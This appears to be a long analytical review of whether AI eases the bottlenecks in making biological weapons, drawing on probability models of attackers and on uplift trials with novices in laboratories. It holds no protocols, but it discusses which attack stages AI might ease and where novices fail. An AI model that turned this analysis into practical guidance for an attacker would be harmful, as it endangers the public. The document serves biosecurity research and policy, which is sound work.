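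On this account, AI advice about a single stage would do little for a badly run programme. Execution uplift could matter more, because an AI that did the work of several specialists would leave fewer people to recruit, coordinate and keep quiet, and the programme would not lose that know-how when staff retired. This extrapolates from her argument and applies only to work that software can do. Her argument also suggests why inspections and police raids work as a defence. They break the continuity that every stage depends on, so the authorities need not know which stage the programme has reached.

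Her reviewers praised the book but questioned how far five cases can support its argument. Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, objected that she never says clearly what counts as success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet for years afterwards the Soviet programme struggled to make a satisfactory battlefield weapon. Hymans therefore suspects that mass killing is easier than making a weapon an army would use, since a terrorist doesn't need to aim precisely or protect friendly troops.

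Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development. She counts something as a weapon only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered, so its makers must have processed it, tested it and found a way to spread it. She excluded the Rajneeshees, an American cult that caused a salmonella outbreak in Oregon, on the same grounds, because their crude method could contaminate only a small area. Her definition is reasonable, but the two cases show that the bottleneck depends on the attacker's aim. A group content with local harm has fewer steps to complete, and her evidence about state programmes is a weaker guide to its chances.

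The Soviet programme had so many problems that Montgomery wondered how it produced anything at all, so its failure to make engineered weapons is poor evidence that such weapons are infeasible. Hymans suggested that the programme's size and fragmentation might even have helped, by sheltering scientists from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that scientists in South Africa's programme had ample freedom and wasted it. With several possible causes and only five programmes, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

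### Have new tools removed the barrier?

The opposing view is that the skills these programmes lacked matter less every year. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015), the biosecurity expert Amesh Adalja describes a standard narrative in which scientific advances have simplified experiments that once required great sophistication, and dangerous organisms are easy to find in nature. Adalja had presented this narrative in many lectures, with the caveat that a lot of tacit knowledge was still necessary. The same reasoning led an American commission on weapons of mass destruction to predict in 2008 that an attack, most likely biological, would occur by 2013, but no such biological attack occurred.

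A missed forecast doesn't show that the tools have failed to lower the barrier, because an attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out. Supporters of the narrative can point out that commercial suppliers now synthesise DNA to order, machines assemble it, and engineers are standardising biological parts so that users need to know less about how they work. In her introduction to the roundtable, the historical sociologist Lynn Eden asks whether the book's claims will hold for a tool like CRISPR-Cas9, but doesn't answer. Scientists described CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012, when the book was nearly complete, and it made gene editing much easier and more precise.

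Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people mistake new technology for a black box that anyone can operate. In her view, a machine and its manual don't contain all the knowledge that went into making them work, and success still depends on teams that build up skills over a long time. She cites a controversial influenza experiment that researchers spent ten years preparing and four years carrying out. The published account ran to eight pages and could not convey everything they had learned.

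Her reply shows that some tacit knowledge is still necessary. This is compatible with the standard narrative, which requires only that the amount needed has fallen. A kit can make one task easy for a novice but leave the next as hard as before, which moves the bottleneck. The five historical programmes are a poor guide to how far it has moved, because they all began before most of these tools existed. Controlled trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without AI are a more direct test.

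The two sides also imply different things about AI. If kits and services have already removed much of the hands-on work, a novice still lacks a plan and some idea of how to use them, which an AI adviser might supply. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, advice adds to a kind of knowledge whose absence seldom held programmes back, and an attacker would gain more from AI that ran experiments.

Public debate about how easy biological weapons are to make may affect how many groups try to make them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, came to suspect that such talk was an American trick to make groups like his waste their time.

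### Two official assessments

Official bodies have tried to identify bottlenecks in advance. *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a National Academies report for the US Department of Defense, examined how synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, had changed the threats the department had to prepare for. The committee judged twelve capabilities on four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the attacker would need, and how well defenders could limit the harm. It then ranked the capabilities by relative concern. The judgements were qualitative, and the committee did not multiply the factors together.

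The committee also listed at least one bottleneck or barrier for eleven of the twelve, along with the developments that could ease it. It used "bottleneck" to mean whatever keeps a capability from working well, which may not be the stage at which an attacker with a complete plan would most often fail.

One entry concerns harmful changes to the human microbiome, the community of microbes that live in and on the body. The bottleneck is that scientists understand the microbiome poorly, and the development to watch is better understanding. An AI would have to help with the research to ease this bottleneck, because passing on existing knowledge wouldn't be enough. Another entry concerns making harmful chemicals with engineered microbes, for which large-scale production is one of several bottlenecks. Advice might help someone who already had a production plant, but the barrier is largely physical,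 so the help would have to come mostly from better equipment and processes.

The committee marked the developments that it expected commercial demand to drive. Such demand may ease a bottleneck without any effort by an attacker. The committee called its assessment a snapshot and expected some bottlenecks to ease.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), written by a second committee, kept the four factors for judging the wider threat but asked only what AI tools trained on biological data add. It didn't cover general chatbots, so its findings don't settle whether chatbots help novices. The committee divided the work into designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and found that AI helped most with ideas and design. It concluded that no tool available at the time could design a virus from scratch, mainly because biologists had too little suitable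 data to train one.

The committee identified physical production as the bottleneck, including the experiments needed to check a design. In one chapter it wrote that AI biological models do not affect this bottleneck at all, but in the summary it wrote only that they do not "necessarily" reduce it. The summary's claim is easier to defend because the committee also found that AI can cut the number of designs that need testing. For example, if a design tool narrows a vaccine team's list from 1,000 candidates to 100, the team has 90% fewer to build and test. Help with design can therefore ease a bottleneck in testing, although it does not help produce the final product in quantity.

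The committee also concluded that the basic problems of producing and delivering biological weapons had not changed in recent years, but it cited two papers from 2002 and 2006, which can't show what happened afterwards. It did expect that better automated laboratories might make building and testing easier, and it considered whether AI agents could reduce the tacit knowledge an attacker needs, both of which would be execution uplift.

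Its main recommendation was an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies would watch for new datasets and AI capabilities and run a further check when one appeared. For example, if someone collected a certain kind of data, agencies would test whether models had gained the ability that the data could teach them. The strategy differs from the 2018 list mainly in treating data as an early warning. It can detect a bottleneck easing if the data are public enough for the agencies to see.

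### The call for whole-chain analysis

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that research on AI and biological weapons has looked at too little of the attack chain. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. Three of these compared chatbot users with people who had only the internet, and none of the three found a clear, statistically significant gain. Access to information is only an early stage, so even a clear gain would not have shown whether chatbot users could complete an attack. An attacker also needs materials, laboratory access and practical skill, and the paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access.

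Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study how AI affects each stage of an attack and how the stages connect, and to focus on models built for biology. At the time, they knew of no experiment linking better information from a chatbot to success at any later stage. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but warned against dismissing the risk from future models.

Peppin and colleagues make a strong case for studying the whole chain, and they are right that an attack could remain unlikely. But help with information can still matter even though it comes early, because the same proportional gain is worth as much at an early stage as at a late one. A whole-chain analysis would also have to cover the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

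At the stages they think the studies neglected, the useful help would mostly be with carrying out the work, through automated laboratories or AI agents that direct them. In 2024 they found no public experiments on using AI to misdirect such laboratories. Advice could still matter at the bench if it helped users find out why an experiment had failed. They cite OpenAI's assessment that its o1 model could help experts with operational planning but could not replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack.

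## Two probability models of a biological attack

Studying the whole chain of a biological attack means combining what happens at each stage and deciding who the attackers are, because a state laboratory and a lone graduate student fail at different stages. Researchers have tried to do both in two published models. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built theirs to find out whether the world should worry more about the many people with few resources or the few people with a lot. Luca Righetti's model estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, and how much a more capable AI would raise it.

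### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson give every potential attacker a level of "power", which roughly means resources. To succeed, an attacker has to pass all N steps of an attack. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for the weakest people, close to one for the strongest, and climbs steeply in between. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Under one such law, every tenfold increase in power leaves a hundredth as many people.

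Suppose that 100,000 weak attackers each have a 0.1 chance of passing any given step, and that 10 strong attackers each have a 0.9 chance. The expected number of successes in each group is its size times the Nth power of the step probability.

| Steps | Expected successes, 100,000 weak attackers | Expected successes, 10 strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
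| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

The ten strong attackers account for 98% of the successes when the chain has six steps, but only 7% when it has three. Each extra step stops nine tenths of the remaining weak attackers but only one tenth of the remaining strong ones, so the strong attackers' share of the successes grows as the chain gets longer. In this example the weak attackers, who are far more numerous, account for most of the successes in chains of up to four steps, and the strong ones do in longer chains.

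Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion with a model that covers actors at every level of power. If an attack happens, its perpetrator is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps in an attack falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Let x be an attacker's power and let the step probability be p = x/(1 + x). Let the number of people with power x fall as 1/x². The number of successes at each level of power is then proportional to

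x^(N−2) / (1 + x)^N

which peaks where p = 1 − 2/N. With six steps, the most common successful attacker has a 67% chance of passing each step, and with three steps a 33% chance. With two steps the peak disappears and the weakest attackers are the most common among those who succeed. The curve and the exponent are illustrative, but any tool that removes steps will push in this direction. It raises the number of successful attacks and also changes who carries them out.

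So far, all the steps have been equally hard. When Sandberg and Nelson let the steps differ, they find that the hardest one is the main limit on attackers. Because the curve is S-shaped, an attacker with some chance at the hardest step will usually have little trouble with the rest. An attacker with a 0.05 chance at the hardest step and a 0.99 chance at each of five others has an overall chance of 0.048. Making the five easy steps certain would raise that only to 0.05. For such an attacker, the claim that only help at the bottleneck matters is very nearly true.

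### One very hard step

Michael Montague, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks biology has a step like this. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he reads Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that the numerous weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger. Their model gives that result only when the chain is short. But Montague also notes that they allowed for one step much harder than all the others, which could overturn the conclusion.

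The step Montague has in mind is spread testing, or finding out whether a newly engineered organism would spread in the real world. He argues that an agent capable of causing a global catastrophe has to spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it. Whether it spreads depends far more on its surroundings than on its design, so nobody can calculate the answer in advance. The developer has to test it, and test again after every design change. Montague estimates that this is "tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times" as difficult as the earlier steps.

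If he is right, only a deliberate and well-funded effort could produce such an agent, which would rule out lone attackers and accidents. States have the money but mostly have easier ways to make war, so he considers ideologically driven organisations of moderate size, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the most relevant threat. He thinks governments should put less effort into controlling access to biological tools and more into intelligence, because a programme large enough to do the testing would leave traces.

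In the two-group example with a three-step chain, weak attackers have 100 expected successes and strong ones 7.3. If one step becomes 10,000 times harder for the weak alone, their chance of passing it falls from 0.1 to 0.00001, their expected successes drop to 0.01, and the strong group is far ahead. But if the step becomes 10,000 times harder for the strong as well, their expected successes also fall by a factor of 10,000, and the weak still lead by about 14 to one. A very hard step therefore protects against numerous weak attackers only if strength helps a great deal in passing it. Montague argues that it does, because repeated testing costs a lot of money, which some organisations have and individuals don't.

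His estimate of the difficulty is a weaker part of the case because he gives no calculation for his figures of tens of thousands and tens of millions. The argument applies only to new agents that could cause a global catastrophe. He accepts that known diseases are dangerous, but thinks they are much less so because doctors already know how to recognise and contain them.

Montague expects the barrier to survive advances in AI because the developer lacks data. He compares the problem to the equation Y = X + 7, which no amount of mathematical skill can solve without more information. The National Academies' 2025 committee also thought that missing data limited design tools, but it took this as a reason to watch for new datasets. Montague doubts that anyone could collect enough, since ecosystems and epidemics become unpredictable beyond a certain point.

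### Easing four steps out of seven

Sandberg and Nelson's model has also been used for the opposite purpose, to argue for regulating a tool that helps a little at several steps. ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins, and its smallest version is free to download. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compare its abilities with a seven-step chain from intention to release. They judge that it could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from results, building and weaponization.

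According to them, Peppin and colleagues, who had called for research on the whole chain, hold that a tool must affect the entire chain before it adds meaningfully to real-world risk. They disagree, citing Sandberg and Nelson's result that fewer steps favour weaker actors, and argue that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. They want the European Union's AI Act to make the developers of such models assess and reduce the risks. The Act does not currently require this for ESM3, partly because the European Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion for which models are covered.

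They are right up to a point, because small gains at several steps multiply. A tool that made each of four steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed would raise the chance of completing the chain about fivefold.

But making a step easier helps less than removing it. If the 100,000 weak attackers face six steps at 0.1 each, raising four of the steps to 0.15 increases their expected successes from 0.1 to 0.5, still far below the strong group's 5.3. To overtake the strong group, they would need a tool that raised those four steps to about 0.3 each, which would give 8.1 expected successes. If the four steps were already easy, at 0.9 each, raising them all to 1 would multiply the chance of success by only 1.52.

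The result therefore depends on how large the gains are and how much room the four steps have to improve. The mapping measures neither. Qureshi and colleagues rated the effect on each step as likely, a realistic possibility or unlikely, which they describe as a subjective judgement, and a likely effect can still be small. If Montague is right about spread testing, a tool could also make all four steps easier without easing the hardest step in the chain.

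### Six numbers for a lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, goes further and estimates every number in the chain. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation, a definition that excludes Aum Shinrikyo. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

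He identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks unlikely today. An attacker must know which virus could cause an epidemic (virus discovery), have the laboratory skill to make it, and obtain materials and work for months without attracting attention (operations). For each barrier, he defines a test result that would show AI had eroded it. For laboratory skill, that result is a randomised trial in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus within three months.

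His model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the operational barrier. R is the yearly rate at which such people try. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups (people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else) and adds the results.

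The evidence for these numbers is uneven. A comes mainly from American statistics on degrees and wealth, which Righetti scales up to the world. He bases D on the death tolls of natural epidemics. There is no direct data for O, so he uses comparable undertakings. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded, but among individuals seeking biological agents only 10 of 48 did. He also considers elaborate heists, of which 18 out of 23 succeeded, and treats that rate as an upper limit.

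L is even harder to estimate. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed. As a rough check, he uses an error rate from surgery. If a specialist gets each of a procedure's 14 hard steps wrong 3% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 0.97¹⁴, or 65%. He adds that treating the steps as independent makes this figure too low.

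L also depends on perseverance, which doesn't appear in the formula. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time spent. On that assumption, 32% of those who put in a month are still working after three months and 8% after a year. In a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions), the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort and 7% after a year. Together, the survey answers imply that 63% of successes would come from people who kept going for at least a year, although few would last that long. To raise novices' overall success rate, an AI would therefore have to speed them up a great deal, so that people who lose interest after three to six months could succeed before they quit.

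### Eleven times the people, seven times the risk

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people in the world could carry out such an attack today, and that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker is 0.15%. If AI crossed the laboratory and operational thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly chance would rise only about sevenfold, to about 1.0%.

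Only L and R change. The share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work rises from 1% to 11%, which is the threshold. Righetti assumes that AI would also help the specialists, and raises their share from 20% to 40%. He raises the share for everyone else to about 1%. He also doubles the rate at which people without a specialist doctorate try, reasoning that a better chance of success makes an attempt more attractive.

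O stays the same, even though the scenario includes an AI that is good at operational planning. Righetti reasons that O applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. Today those people are unusually able or determined, so they would probably be good at operations too. If AI got many ordinary people through the laboratory stage, the average ability of those who reached the operational stage would fall, which means that making one step easier can lower the probability of success at the next. He assumes that this effect roughly cancels the AI's help.

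The table multiplies the central estimates from his detailed chapters. The inputs in his summary table are too heavily rounded for this, since multiplying them gives about 152,000 capable people, while his summary table lists 89,000. His tables also label O as the chance of being caught or stopped, but the calculation works only if the figures for O are chances of success.

| Group | Capable people, today | Capable people, with AI | Attempts per million capable people a year, today | Attempts per million capable people a year, with AI | Share of risk, today | Share of risk, with AI |
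|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 19,500 | 39,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76% | 21% |
| Other science and engineering graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 20% | 61% |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3% | 18% |
| All | 97,500 | 1,131,000 | | | | |

The totals are slightly higher than Righetti's because he ran 100,000 simulations with a range of values for each parameter, while the table uses a single value for each. Multiplying the totals by the attempt rates gives one attack every 130 years today and one every 18 years with AI. If each attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.1%, close to his result.

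The risk rises about sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because AI only doubles the number of specialists. Specialists make up a fifth of the capable people today but account for three quarters of the risk, because Righetti thinks they are at least ten times as likely to try as anyone else. Nearly all of the million newly capable people come from the groups that seldom try, so each adds less risk than the average capable person does today. If the attempt rates had stayed the same, the risk would have risen 4.4 times. Doubling the rate for everyone except the specialists brings the increase to 7.4 times.

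The same overtaking occurs in this model, although its assumptions differ from Sandberg and Nelson's. Most of the risk comes from a small number of skilled people today, but shifts to the more numerous unskilled people once AI makes the laboratory step easier.

This also shows that the result is most sensitive to the assumed rate of attempts. If novices were ten times less willing to try than Righetti assumes, both before and after AI, the risk would rise by a factor of only 2.7, because specialists would account for even more of the risk. If novices were ten times more willing, it would rise by a factor of 19. Attempts are the part of the chain with the least public evidence, and Righetti's 90% interval for the specialists' attempt rate spans a hundredfold range, from 0.03 to 3 per million.

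He also considers an AI that crosses the virus discovery threshold. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because the average epidemic would be four times as deadly.

### Stacked barriers or a single bottleneck

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single barrier blocks every attempt at epidemic terrorism today, and that removing any one barrier would not make attempts certain to succeed. Several compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Righetti therefore looks at what happens when AI weakens several barriers at once.

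He tests this by changing one number at a time for the science graduates. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000. Righetti says other bottlenecks limit the effect of the laboratory change.

In his formula, though, the other barriers can't limit the gain. A tenfold gain in L multiplies the science graduates' risk by ten however hard the remaining steps are. The total rises only by a factor of 2.8 because these graduates contribute just a fifth of it today. Raising their attempt rate instead multiplies the total by 7.6, and doing both multiplies it by 69, because their part is then much larger than everyone else's. The interaction he found is real, but much of it comes from summing risk across groups of attackers.

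The absolute gain from removing one barrier is smaller when the remaining barriers are strong. Suppose an attack faces two barriers, and the one removed let through one attacker in ten. Removing it adds 90 successful attacks per thousand attempts if the other barrier also lets through one in ten, but only about one if the other lets through one in a thousand.

In Righetti's estimates, the bottleneck depends on the attacker. A science graduate has a 1% chance of succeeding at the laboratory stage, a 26% chance at the operational stage, and a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. The laboratory probability could rise a hundredfold and the others at most fivefold, so the laboratory stage is by far the main bottleneck for novices. For a specialist, the three figures are 20%, 65% and 20%. The laboratory and epidemic probabilities could each rise fivefold, so a specialist has two equal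 bottlenecks.

The interviewees are right that nothing blocks every attempt. Even with a 1% success rate at the laboratory stage, about 200,000 science graduates would get through it, and 52,000 of them would also manage the operational side. The interviewees are also right that no single improvement would make success certain, because a science graduate with perfect laboratory skill would still have only about a 5% chance of causing an epidemic. But one step can still have much more room for improvement than the rest.

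The smallest number in the model concerns willingness, which isn't a technical barrier. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that it is so small because biological weapons are bad weapons as well as hard to make. Nobody can aim a virus or control when it spreads. People who want to do harm tend to choose the tool most likely to achieve their goal, and for almost any goal another tool works better. An AI that made the laboratory work easier would not change this. Righetti's doubled attempt rate assumes that difficulty also puts people off, but if the weapon's other drawbacks matter more, the rate might hardly move.

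### What the reviewers thought

In the spring of 2025, Righetti paid six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters to check his estimates. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave their own ranges for each parameter, and saw the results the model calculated from them. They then gave a final judgement, which could differ from the model's result. Afterwards they saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

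| | Righetti, today | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, today | Reviewers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 3.3% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers' median estimates are close to his, though somewhat lower with AI. The six experts, taken alone, expected a smaller change than he did. They thought the number of capable people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a factor of 4.7, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%. Like him, they expected risk to grow more slowly than the number of capable people.

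This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read his numbers before giving their own, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Even so, for some parameters, one reviewer's whole 90% range lay outside another's. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in the earlier survey had not seen his estimates, and their answers were even further apart. He gave that survey little weight for the attempt rate because some of the forecasts seemed unreasonably high to him, and little for the epidemic stage because respondents were split over whether known viruses could cause an epidemic at all.

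Uncertainty also grows along the chain. The reviewers' ranges cover about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. Righetti's intervals with and without AI overlap over most of their length, but the two scenarios can still be compared because they share some of the uncertainty. If one release in a hundred became an epidemic instead of one in five, the risk would be twenty times lower in both scenarios, and AI would still multiply it by seven. Righetti's model is therefore more reliable for comparing the scenarios than for estimating the risk in either. Results from laboratory trials with novices could replace some of the guesses about L.

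The comparison still depends on Righetti's assumption that a release has the same 20% chance of becoming an epidemic whichever group carries it out. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that the chance varies with the attacker's training. If novices' releases became epidemics a tenth as often as specialists' did, AI would raise the total risk by a factor of 2.7 instead of seven. Montague would put the novices' chance of causing a global catastrophe with a new agent near zero. If that is right, the million newly capable people would add almost nothing to that risk.

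## Laboratory trials: does AI help novices at the bench?

The share of novices who could make a virus, with and without AI, was one of the most uncertain guesses in Righetti's model. Researchers can measure something close to it in an uplift trial. They randomly assign volunteers to do the same task with either the internet alone (the control group) or the internet and an AI model. The uplift is the difference in results between the two groups. Nobody has published such a trial of a whole attack chain. Early trials tested planning on paper, and later ones tested physical work in a laboratory.

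### Plans on paper

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published trials in early 2024. RAND asked 36 people, working in teams, to plan an imaginary biological attack, and tested two public chatbots, which sometimes refused to help. One slightly raised the plans' scores and the other slightly lowered them, but neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. The model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these gains were not statistically significant either.

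In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. On a broad set of written biology problems, novices using several leading models of mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. Both results are now dated, since the models are several generations old.

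A high-scoring plan may not work, because one fatal error is enough to make it fail, however good the rest is. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained critical mistakes. None of these participants had to carry out their plans, so the trials measured uplift only at the planning stage.

### Three days at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, who had never done biology at a bench. Each had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, and had to complete one day's work before starting the next. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The trial resembles a short attack chain in which each day is a step with its own probability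 of success.

| First attempt | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Day three | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Finished | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Day two was the bottleneck for both groups, and most of the AI group's advantage came from that day. Its advantage was a factor of 1.25 on day one and 2.4 on day two, for a combined factor of three.

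With five people in each group, a threefold gain is very weak evidence. If the AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, dividing the ten at random would still put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The researchers report three of five for the control group, but they describe only two successes, one on each attempt.

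When volunteers got stuck, an expert also offered guidance, which an attacker working alone would not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and think the task was too easy to separate the groups well. In preparatory sessions, they also noticed that a version of the AI with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

### Eight weeks, 153 novices

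The research non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. One group of 77 got the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other 76 people got the internet with AI tools blocked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

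The five tasks were a pipetting warm-up, three core tasks and a measurement task. The core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stand in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used safe materials and kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody made anything dangerous. The percentages below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the ratios from Hong and colleagues.

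| Task | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

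Four people with AI and five without it finished all three core tasks. The interval on that comparison runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half. The organisers had planned for far more successes, about 19% in the control group and 40% with AI. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

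Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made a typical task 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people pass from one step to the next and an early lead carries forward. The clearest gain was in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the others, and the AI group as a whole succeeded about six days sooner on average.

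The best estimate of the difference between the groups is a loss of 1.4 percentage points, and the upper end of the interval is a gain of 6.9. Even that upper end is below the ten-point gain that Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had set as the warning sign for laboratory skill, although his test was for science graduates working for three months on a real virus.

### Where the novices got stuck

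Treating the core tasks as a chain shows that the AI's clearest gain, in growing cells, came at the step with the least room for improvement. Participants had to get cells growing before they could try to produce the virus. In the control group, 42 of 76 people grew the cells and nine of those 42 went on to produce the virus, so the step probabilities are 0.55 and 0.21. The success rate for assembling DNA was 0.18. Perfect help with the cells could therefore have raised the chain's success by a factor of at most 1.8, while perfect help with either of the other tasks could have raised it by a factor of about five. Assembling DNA had the most room for improvement, but the AI group did slightly worse at it than the control group. These probabilities are rough, because participants chose how to divide their time and the organisers opened the tasks on different dates.

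As with Mueller's twenty barriers, people who get through one hard step tend to get through the next. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at making the virus, about 1.7 people in the control group and 2.2 in the AI group would have completed the chain. The actual numbers were five and four. More people made the virus with AI (14 against nine), but fewer of them had also assembled the DNA. If one person in each group had done differently, the headline result would have reversed.

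### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, used participants' notebooks and chat logs to examine the trial's DNA task. The task begins with deciding which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them, which people can do entirely at a computer. The analysis complicates some readers' conclusion that the trial proved novices are kept out of biology by tacit knowledge that nobody can get from a chatbot.

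Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The original analysis counted what people requested instead of what they used. By that count, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials and only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which suggests that nearly everyone passes the planning step and four in five then fail at the bench. But many people had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones.

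| Step in the DNA task (AI group) | Original coding | From the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Made the right choice | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Then succeeded at the bench | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

On the second reading, the two steps are about equally hard, and half of the difficulty is in a choice that an AI could in principle advise on correctly. If everyone had chosen correctly, and those who chose wrongly were as skilled at the bench as the rest, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose badly may also be worse at the bench. Still, the models often answered this question wrongly, and Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

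Growing cells, by contrast, was easier than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had thought it would be hard because people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it using the internet. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so it seems people can learn some supposedly tacit skills quite well from video.

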